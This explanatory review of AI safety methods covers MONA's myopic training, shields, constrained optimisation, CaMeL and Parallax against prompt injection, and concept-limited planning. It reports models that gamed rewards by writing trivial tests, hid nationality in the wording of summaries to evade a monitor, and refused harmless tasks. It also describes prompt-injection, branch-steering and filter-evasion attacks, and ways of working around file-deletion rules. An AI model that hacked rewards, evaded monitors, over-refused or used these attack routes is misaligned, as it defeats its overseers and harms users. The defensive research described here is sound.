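$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment, and $r^A$ is the *approval reward*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer.

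MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent gets the high reward only by combining two or more steps. Suppose the agent in the build cache example first edits the script that measures free space, and the script then reports a huge number. Ordinary training credits the edit with the reward for that number. Under MONA, the edit's reward depends only on how an engineer rates it at the time. The engineer only has to find the edit odd and rate it below an ordinary deletion, even without realising that it is part of a trick.

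Farquhar and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem about control incentives, using the path criterion of Everitt, Carey and colleagues. Under ordinary training, a path runs from the action at step $i$ through every later state to every later reward:

$$a_i\rightarrow s_i\rightarrow s_{i+1}\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow s_j\rightarrow r_j$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive over all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count towards the choice of $a_i$, so the paths end at those two rewards. The agent has a control incentive over the state and the two rewards at that step, but not over any later state or reward.

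The theorem is about what training rewards, and a trained model could still pursue long-term hacks for other reasons. For example, Farquhar and colleagues mention that developers might give a model a "character" that leads it to do so. An agent could also stumble into a hack if the first step happened to earn high approval on other grounds. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for hacks, but because it can happen, they cannot prove that myopic training rules out any class of hacks.

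### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

The overseer has to judge an action before seeing its outcome. If the approval for step $i$ depended on later states, the action could again affect the agent's reward through those states, and the incentive would return. In the extreme case, the overseer plays out the whole episode and bases its approval on the final reward, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

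Of the many options short of that, the safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, which excludes any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to ask the looser question of how useful the action is, given that the agent will carry on from there. People can often recognise a good plan that they could not have devised. An overseer could also use a prediction market to answer the question, but traders might notice that a hack was under way and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning the reason. The overseer would then reinforce the hack without knowing it.

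The paper's results on capability involve the same risk. If the approval equals the future reward that an expert would collect, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert in every state. If it equals the future reward under the best possible policy, meaning the one that earns the most reward in the environment, MONA finds that policy. When the environment's reward is a flawed proxy, that policy may be a hack, and approval calculated from the proxy will lead the agent to it. The method helps only if the overseer uses something other than the proxy to judge which steps are promising.

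### Writing tests and reviewing loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, under identical rewards, in two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Each episode had two steps.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but had no instructions to check how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with separate high-quality tests to measure whether the code worked.

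The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. Under ordinary training, lowering the judge's score for the tests from 1 to 0.5 therefore reduces the total reward by 0.05, while passing all the tests instead of half of them increases it by 0.5. The system can thus get a higher reward by writing worse tests that are easier to pass. MONA removes this incentive because the code score doesn't affect the reward for the first step, writing the tests.

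After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model learned to write weak tests that incorrect code could pass. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the models given ordinary training earned more of the observed reward, but the MONA models did better on the separate tests.

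This setup was somewhat artificial. The underlying model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of MONA's creators, why the MONA model did not also write trivial tests, since these can be correct. Lindner answered that the judge probably gave fuller tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never tried a judge that scored correctness alone.

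Both methods used the same judge, so the horizon still explains the difference between them. But MONA appears to have needed an overseer with at least a slight preference for the honest first step. If the overseer is indifferent, training doesn't push the model either way, and the outcome depends on what the model already tended to do.

In the second experiment, the model reviewed synthetic loan applications. It first had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality matched the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one earned −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

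MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary training exceeded it, which should have been impossible. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise under either method, but the ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through the general wording of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, that model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. They ran each method five times.

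In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The results barely changed, probably because the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The monitor's feedback therefore had little effect on the outcome, and MONA's advantage came from cutting the link between the two steps.

That link is easy to restore by accident. In another version, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The frozen model could not learn to cooperate, but the agent learned to write summaries that swayed it, and nationality influenced the decisions again. The same problem arises if an overseer waits to see what happens after a step before approving it, even if the agent plays no part in the later steps.

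MONA may also have done better here because the training was weak. Its second step still rewards the model for using any trace of nationality that remains in the summary by chance. Lindner told Filan that stronger training might have taught the model to detect such traces.

### Longer sequences in a small grid

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, has longer episodes but is only a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. The second reward outweighs the penalty for the extra steps, which is at most 0.5 because an episode lasts no more than 50 steps.

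Here the researchers could vary the horizon directly, from one step to the whole episode. They took the approval reward from a policy that performs the task as intended and added different amounts of random noise to simulate worse overseers. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did not block the camera. Longer horizons made blocking more common. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizon. Longer horizons became safe when the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, but in practice nobody will know in advance how many steps a hack takes.

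The MONA paper also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed that behavior. This is evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't just make the agent less likely to discover hacks.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data that the original team released. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0% reward hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Because these figures come from the original runs, they confirm what the team reported but do not replicate it.

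The approval in those runs came from a policy that already had the right answer, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced it with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers that predict whether a move belongs to intended behaviour or to hacking. The approval reward was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

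It is hard to conclude much about safety from this experiment. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The agent also failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to hack. Heath acknowledges that the overseer may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, and that longer training could bring back either the competence or the hacking.

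Realistic tests on language-model agents would be much more informative. In a June 2025 interview, Lindner said the team had hoped to run such tests but had not managed to. When the project began, agents explored long tasks too poorly for reinforcement learning to work well, but Lindner expected the tests to be much easier by then. The team also built a harder environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried several ways of colluding under ordinary training but settled on honest bidding under both methods, so the comparison was inconclusive.

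### What happens within a step

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Flattering a user in a single reply is also a one-step hack, as is the deletion in the build cache example, which takes one command. An overseer who doesn't know that another team needs the file has no reason to disapprove of deleting it.

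Much therefore depends on how large a step is. In Lindner's example of an agent doing research, developers might let it work for an hour and judge whether its approach was good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. A longer step gives the agent more room both to find a better method and to deceive the overseer. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. Nobody knows how short that step would be for a system far more capable than people.

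Developers can also keep the steps small and let the agent optimise over several of them. This usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunity to hack, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

The agent can also manipulate the overseer. Under MONA's theorem, the agent still has a control incentive over its current approval, so it gains by making a bad action look good. Letting the agent explain its action could help the overseer judge that action, but it also gives the agent another way to mislead.

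Filan asked Lindner about an objection from Richard Ngo, in which an overseer approves the first paragraph of a book after imagining that the finished book will sell well, without realising that it will sell well as propaganda. The agent has then earned approval for the start of a long-term hack without having to persuade anyone. Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under myopic training, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, because each early step would have to look better to the overseer than the honest alternatives.

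The overseer in this example is good at predicting success but bad at predicting how it will happen. An overseer who could predict both would object, while one who could predict neither would have no special reason to approve. Lindner found it hard to imagine an ordinary human overseer with this dangerous combination. Filan suggested a case where it seems quite natural, in which the agent sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer can tell that the company or program will probably hit the target, but not what it will do along the way. Lindner replied that approving this would amount to rewarding the outcome in advance, and that his team had no general method for designing approval that avoids the problem.

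### Good plans that nobody foresees

An agent that learns only steps an overseer finds promising will also miss excellent plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

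Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example too pessimistic. Strong players found the move strange but took it seriously, so a panel of experts might have approved it. Some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered would be harder for experts to approve, because people see their merit only after playing out about ten more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval of its moves and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would test MONA's main promise, that people can evaluate much better work than they can produce. Filan thought a graduate student could run the experiment, and Lindner replied that such systems are no longer that hard to train.

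The burden of using MONA also varies by task. Lindner noted that developers already train chatbots in roughly this way, usually optimising one response at a time against human ratings. MONA would change much more for agents that work on long tasks, where developers would have to pay for approval of intermediate steps. It is unclear how MONA compares with quantilizers. Lindner saw no clear winner in theory, because each method has a setting that trades performance for safety.

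The paper advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes could do only limited damage, and recommended better monitoring first. It made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all, because ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach a model to evade it. The general advice depended on developers being able to detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. The cheating rates that Gray Swan published in late 2026 can't show whether developers can still do this, since a benchmark counts only the cheating that its designers know how to detect.

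## Limiting which plans a system can produce

Under MONA, a harmful step that the overseer dislikes earns less reward, but the agent can still take it. Designers can instead remove harmful plans from the set a system chooses from, as with the chess program that never considers giving up its queen. They can delete unsafe actions during the search, settle the whole plan before the system reads anything an outsider could have written, or put a checker between the program that proposes actions and the one that carries them out.

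### Removing actions during the search

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed the first of these for reinforcement learning, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A *shield* is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. Engineers compute it before training from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule states in formal logic what must never happen. The model lists the changes that could follow each action, but not their probabilities. Neither the rule nor the model needs to include the reward.

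The computation treats safety as a game in which the environment always responds in the worst way the model allows. It finds the set $W$ of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. In a state $s$, the shield then permits only the actions

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ is in } W\}.$$

Take a robot that moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, on this grid:

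| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | |
| **B** | start | ice | goal |
| **C** | | lava | |

The robot must never enter the lava. The computation starts with the eight cells that aren't lava and removes the ice cell, because the robot may slide down from there into the lava whichever way it tries to move. Each of the other seven cells has a move to another of the seven, so the computation stops. The shield blocks the two moves into the lava (from C1 and C3) and the three moves onto the ice (from A2, B1 and B3). The robot has to go around the top, which takes four moves instead of two.

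The rule mentioned only lava, but the computation ruled out the ice too. Alshiekh and colleagues give a less obvious case, a water tank that must not reach 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay in each position for at least three seconds, so opening it could add 6 litres before it can be closed, while nothing drains out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit that was computed automatically rather than derived by an engineer.

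The experiments tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the water tank. The shielded agents never broke the safety rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster, although in the larger grid only one shielded version found the best path.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the situation. The shield fails badly when the model is wrong, because the construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent. Once the observed water level contradicted the model, the shield would stop blocking anything. The shield also has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions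 that the shield corrected.

### Bounding the average instead

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a looser alternative. The agent collects a cost as well as a reward, and designers limit the cost it may incur on average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the budget. Suppose reaching the goal in the grid earns 10, each move loses 1, and a robot on the ice has a 5% chance of sliding into the lava. Crossing the ice earns $0.95\times 10-2=7.5$ on average, and the detour earns $10-4=6$. If falling in has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the best policy crosses the ice in one run out of five, chosen at random. It earns $0.2\times 7.5+0.8\times 6=6.3$ on average, slightly more than the shielded robot. The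 robot ends up in the lava in one run out of 100, which is exactly what the budget allows.

A budget of zero would produce the same route as the shield. But an agent that learned the costs by trial and error would probably fall in a few times first, whereas a shield works from the first step of training.

If no action is perfectly safe, a strict shield would permit nothing, so bounding the risk makes more sense. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that does this with adjustable thresholds. In one of its worlds, an agent crosses a slippery cliff beside lava, and the toolkit calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever falling in. The toolkit generates its model of each world automatically, which is feasible because the worlds are small simulated grids.

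*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists constrained optimisation and runtime shields among the safeguards for agents built on language models. But an agent that handles email has no model of its environment nearly as complete as the one for the water tank.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted material

Designers of such an agent may at least know where one danger enters. In a *prompt injection* attack, somebody hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Google DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to prevent this. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

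Suppose a user asks an office agent to send the build cache report to whoever Dana named in her last message. A planning model reads the request, but not the message, and writes a short program along these lines:

```
message = latest_message(sender="Dana")
address = reader("Who should get the report?", message, returns=EmailAddress)
report  = open_file("cache_report.txt")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
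```

A special interpreter runs the program. It stores Dana's message under a name without showing the text to the planning model. The second line passes the message to a *reader*, a separate language model that has no tools and must return an email address. The interpreter records that this address came from a message an outsider could have written. Tags called *capabilities* hold this history and list who may see each piece of data. Before the last line runs, a policy checks the tags. The email goes out if the address is already trusted. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve sending it.

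Suppose an attacker adds a line to the message telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox. Even if the line corrupts the reading model's output, that model has no tools, and the program has no forwarding step. Untrusted text therefore cannot add an action to the plan, a property called *control-flow integrity*. The attacker could instead plant a false address for the report, which changes the data in a step the plan already contains. Willison's 2023 proposal for separate planning and reading models was open to this second attack, which CaMeL's policies are meant to stop.

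### What a fixed plan costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency, with attacks hidden in the data that the tools return. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%, but the paper it cites for this figure is about a different subject.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL directly with undefended agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents, each team led by a coordinator that handed out subtasks. They switched off CaMeL's data policies, so their results measure the effect of the fixed plan alone.

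| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

On average, CaMeL reduced the rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, but the drop was much smaller for GPT-5.5, which suggests that stronger models are better at planning without seeing the data. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% with no defense and 84.4% with CaMeL.

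In the top row, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by 13 percentage points with no measurable gain in security, because none of the attacks worked on the model even without CaMeL. The argument for restricting GPT-5.5 therefore has to rest on attacks that aren't in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues make this point, noting that a large public competition produced successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

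*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much tests with fixed attacks can miss. It used a language model to rewrite injections over six rounds, based only on which ones had succeeded, and tried them against ten defences. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models.

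*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss of usefulness. In its tests, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, which lets an agent look at each result before choosing its next action, completed 59. The tests ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may explain some of the gap. When attacks were present, CaMeL completed 195 of 629 tasks and SecureClaw completed 356. Some of those failures come from the benchmark itself, since *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that an AgentDojo injection can overwrite information the task needs, such as the details of a bill to pay.

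Most of CaMeL's failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues happened because the planning model committed to a plan too early. Sometimes only a tool's result showed that another action was needed, and the program had no step for it. In other cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for something similar, and the program continued as normal.

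A request such as "do everything on my to-do list at this web address" is harder still, because the list determines the actions and a planner that may not read the list can't write a program for them. These requests are also the riskiest. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the action open, compared with 43.3% when it specified everything. So this restriction limits agents most on the requests where they most need protection. Some designers openly accept that trade-off. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper that deliberately constrains agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks.

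### Plans with many branches, and plans that call other agents

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write plans that cover whatever might appear there, such as a branch that closes a cookie notice if there is one. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

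The design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. That figure counts a task as done if any of five separate plans succeeds. With one plan per task, the figure was 28%.

A plan with more branches can handle more situations, but it also gives an attacker more actions to trigger. In *branch steering*, the attacker leaves the plan unchanged and deceives the model that reads the screen. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already had a branch for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but attacks got past both.

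Control-flow integrity can also fail when agents instruct each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three GPT-5.2 agents, each protected by CaMeL, send a coworker a summary of some job applicants. An attacker had planted a database entry with an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both kept the entry from their planning models, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treats its instructions as trusted, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

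All the attacks that got past CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. Their fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This reduced successful attacks to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed from 73.2% to 66.0%. The interpreter can still miss some indirect dependencies, such as when untrusted data determines whether a line of code runs.

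### Separating the component that reasons from the one that acts

CaMeL trusts its planning model, whereas *Parallax* assumes that an attacker may already control the model that proposes actions. This model runs in its own process and can only send proposals to a validator, which it can't read or change. In the validator, fixed rules in compiled code settle most cases, classifiers deal with some of the others, and a language model with a limited budget judges the rest. A separate engine then carries out the approved proposals without reasoning about them.

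Labels on sensitive data let the validator detect when a password that the agent read in one step appears in a network request several steps later. Before a destructive action, the engine saves the current state so that people can undo the damage. In the build cache example, the other team could get its file back even if the validator had approved the deletion. But restoring a saved state would not unsend a mistaken email.

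*Parallax* tests its system by leaving out the model and sending harmful tool calls straight to the validator. The default configuration blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) with no false alarms, and the strictest configuration blocked all 280. Leaving out the model is sensible because a well-behaved model could otherwise improve the result by refusing to attack. But PIGuard also had a perfect score against prepared attacks until somebody adapted them. The design also partly conflicts with the paper's own argument against language-level safeguards, because it sends the hardest cases to a language model.

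The validator judges one action at a time, so the agent can still react to what it reads, and it could work through the to-do list that CaMeL cannot handle. But someone or something has to recognise a harmful action when it comes up.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A planner barred from one harmful plan still optimises the same objective, so it finds the closest permitted plan, which often has the same effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, named this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

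Suppose the engineers in the build cache example forbid the agent from deleting other teams' files. The agent could still cut the large file to zero length, or move it to a temporary folder that the system empties every night. Either plan frees 9,100 MB, while deleting the forty stale files frees only 7,000 MB. The planner will choose to delete the stale files only once the engineers have blocked every harmful plan that scores higher.

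A shield can produce this result directly. In one version by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent ranks candidate actions and the shield picks the highest-ranked one that the rule permits. If the agent ranks deleting the file first and emptying it second, and the rule forbids only deletion, the shield empties the file.

The same shield avoids the problem if the rule describes an outcome, such as "every file that somebody opened this week still exists with its contents unchanged". The computation then rules out emptying such a file, moving it to the temporary folder, and any other sequence of steps that could destroy it according to the model, even if nobody thought of those steps beforehand.

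The same objection applies wherever the rule or the model leaves something out. If the model records only file names and sizes, the agent could replace the file with one of the same name and nominal size that contains only zeros. Many file systems store long runs of zeros without using disk space, so this would free the 9,100 MB. Nothing would change in the model, but the other team would have lost its work.

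Attackers who search for a wording that works do much the same thing. PIGuard looks for text that reads like an instruction, so an attacker can get around it by writing the injection as ordinary data. CaMeL's rule depends on where the text came from, which rewording can't change. The attacker can still use the branches and data that the plan already uses, or channels that the interpreter doesn't track. In Tallam and Miller's example of an untracked channel, a program fetches a web page as many times as a secret number specifies. Anyone who can read the page's access log learns the number, although the program never sent it anywhere.

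CaMeL's rule about origins also restricts only outsiders. If the planning model itself is optimising for megabytes freed, it can write a line that deletes the large file. No untrusted text influenced that plan, so it has perfect control-flow integrity, and only a policy on the deletion tool could stop it. *Parallax*, by contrast, treats the model as an adversary, so the objection applies in full to its validator. The paper's list of expected attacks includes disguised commands and chains of commands that look harmless one by one, which are ways around a rule that inspects commands.

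A formal solver can prove that a plan meets every condition it received, but this does not make the plan safe if the request is harmful. If asked for the fewest commands that free 9,000 MB, a solver would correctly return a plan that deletes the large file. CaMeL likewise treats its user's request as trusted, and Tallam and Miller warn that attackers can use phishing to make that request malicious. They suggest screening requests for suspicious links and phrases, but attackers can get past a phrase filter by rewording the request.

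A fixed plan is at least written out before the system acts, so people can inspect and approve it first, as Foerster and colleagues point out. That seems realistic for a typical AgentDojo program of about 50 lines, but less so for their own plans for operating a computer, which averaged 213 lines.

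## Limiting the concepts a system can plan with

A shield that tracks only file names and sizes can't protect a file's contents, because its model doesn't include them. Some designers would still leave things out of a planner's model on purpose. For example, a planner with no concept of its operators cannot plan to deceive them. Designers could cap how many concepts a plan may use, or keep a whole subject, such as human psychology, out of the system's model. How much safety this would bring depends on what a planner does when facts are removed from its model, which planning theory describes fairly precisely.

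### Dropping a fact

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, use a standard planning model with four parts:

$$M=\langle F,A,I,G\rangle$$

$F$ is the set of facts, each of which can be true or false. $A$ is the set of actions, $I$ lists the facts that are true at the start, and $G$ lists those that must be true at the end. Each action requires some facts to be true, and makes some facts true and others false. A valid plan is a sequence of possible actions that leads from $I$ to $G$. An abstraction deletes some of the facts everywhere they occur.

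Suppose a robot has to get from the hall to the kitchen. It can cut through the study, where it always knocks over a vase, or go around by the corridor.

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the study | in hall | in kitchen | in hall, vase intact |
| Enter the corridor | in hall | in corridor | in hall |
| Leave the corridor | in corridor | in kitchen | in corridor |

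The robot starts in the hall, and the vase is intact. The goal is for the robot to be in the kitchen with the vase still intact. The only valid plan is to enter the corridor and then go from there to the kitchen.

Removing the fact "vase intact" deletes it from the start, the goal and the effects of the first action, so the goal is just for the robot to be in the kitchen. The corridor plan still works, but so does cutting through the study, which takes one action instead of two. A planner that prefers short plans will take the shortcut and break the vase, and its model will show only that the robot has moved.

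This holds for any facts $P$ that somebody drops in this way. If $\Pi_M$ is the set of valid plans in the full model and $f_P(M)$ is the model without $P$, then

$$\Pi_M\subseteq\Pi_{f_P(M)}.$$

Deleting a fact from a planning model can remove a requirement from an action or from the goal, but it can't add one, so every old plan stays valid and new ones may appear. Sreedharan and colleagues use this to explain to people why a task is impossible. If rocks prevent a rover from reaching its goal, no valid plan exists until the rocks are deleted from the model, which shows that they were the obstacle.

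The omission does protect the vase in one respect. Suppose somebody gives the robot a malicious goal whose only condition is "vase broken". If the model has no such fact, the goal is empty and the planner meets it by doing nothing. However, the planner also can't reject an action on the grounds that it would break the vase. Leaving out a concept therefore helps against harms that a system would cause only by aiming at them. Deceiving an overseer over a long period may be one of these, since it probably takes planning. Leaving out a concept doesn't help against accidents such as the robot breaking a vase while doing something else.

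Such accidents are a familiar problem in robotics. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its designers overlooked the rug when they built its model. The paper proposes having a person who knows about the rug change the surroundings, much as somebody could move the vase out of the study. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, regard gaps in a model as inevitable in complex settings, whether the model was written by a person or learned by a machine. Deliberately limiting a system's concepts adds more gaps.

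### What a sound abstraction guarantees

Planners need abstraction, so it matters which details they can safely ignore. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) defines a test for this. The test uses a detailed description of an agent and its surroundings, an abstract description, and a mapping $m$ from the abstract to the detailed. The mapping turns each abstract action into a detailed program that carries it out, and each abstract fact into a detailed condition. In the paper's example, an agent takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The abstract action "deliver" becomes "unload, then get a signature", and the abstract fact "delivered" becomes "unloaded and signed for".

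The abstraction is *sound* if every world that fits the detailed description matches some world that fits the abstract one. Two worlds match if they agree on all the abstract facts, an action is possible in the abstract world exactly when some detailed way of carrying it out is possible in the detailed one, and the worlds still match after the action.

Suppose the abstract description implies that a plan $\alpha$ is possible and that a condition $\phi$ will hold at the end. Soundness guarantees that, under the detailed description, $\alpha$ can be carried out and $m(\phi)$ holds after every way of carrying it out. Soundness also lets the planner work out the details of each step separately, without going back to change an earlier one.

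The vase-free model passes this test. No action requires the vase to be intact, so every plan that is possible in the model is also possible in the house, and the robot reaches the kitchen. The guarantee covers only conditions that the abstract description can express, which don't include the state of the vase.

Omitting the vase would make the model unsound if the robot had to break the vase to get a key inside it. The model would allow the robot to pick up the key straight away, and the plan would fail. Checking for soundness therefore detects omissions that make plans fail, but not omissions that make successful plans destructive.

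Requiring an abstraction to be *complete* as well as sound doesn't help. Completeness is the converse condition, that whenever the detailed description implies that some version of an abstract plan works, the abstract description implies it too. The vase-free model meets both conditions, and the robot still breaks the vase. The café example is sound but not complete, because its abstract description doesn't record whether the shipment has priority and so leaves open a route that the detailed description rules out.

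Soundness is more useful for safety when designers keep the facts they care about in the abstract model. If a sound model includes "vase intact" and the plan preserves it, then every way of carrying out the plan leaves the vase intact. A person could check three abstract steps instead of hundreds of motor commands. But the guarantee applies only at the end of each abstract step. If a single step opens a fire door and closes it again, the model shows only that the door is shut before and after, and broader steps can include more temporary changes that the model misses. Designers also have to know beforehand which facts to protect.

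### Counting concepts and layers

Optimisation-bounding, the research proposal that used the chess example, suggests two limits. A *concept budget* would cap the number of concepts in a plan. A cap on *abstraction depth* would limit the number of layers between a plan's broadest steps and the elementary actions that carry them out. Neither limit has a worked-out definition, so it is unclear what to count.

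The simplest way to limit a planner's model is to cap the number of facts in it. The full vase model has four facts, so a limit of three forces the planner to drop one. A planner that keeps whatever helps it reach the kitchen will keep the three locations and drop the vase. This abstraction let the robot take the shortcut, so the tighter limit made the robot less safe.

A budget could instead leave the model intact and reject any plan that involves too many concepts. This reduces the number of available plans, but it can also rule out precautions, because they add concepts to a plan. In the build cache example, deleting a file involves only the file, while first asking another team whether it still needs the file adds a team, a message and a reply.

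The number of concepts also depends on how the model is written. One variable with six values, one for each combination of the robot's three locations and the vase's two states, holds the same information as the four facts, so a planner can use it as a single concept in their place. Similarly, one variable with 1,024 values can replace ten separate facts.

Counting bits of information would prevent this trick. Telling six situations apart takes $\log_2 6\approx 2.6$ bits whatever their labels, and leaving out the vase's state saves exactly one bit. But a limit on bits restricts how many distinctions a model can make, not which ones. Representing whether the vase is intact takes one bit, and so does representing whether an overseer is watching. If the second fact helps the system score higher and the first doesn't, optimisation will favour keeping the second.

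Abstraction depth has a similar weakness. In the café example, replacing "deliver" with "unload, then get a signature" wherever it occurs would remove one layer from the plan without changing the behaviour it describes. Layers mainly reduce the search. If a plan has ten abstract steps and there are five ways to carry out each one, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, combinations. With a sound abstraction, the planner can settle one step at a time and consider at most 50 options.

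A cap on depth would make long plans harder to find, and would hinder bridge design as much as sabotage. An agent that can write programs could also get around the cap by putting a complicated procedure in a script and running it with one command, which would count as a single elementary action.

Both limits also assume that a planner has concepts somebody can list and count, which is far from obvious for a neural network.

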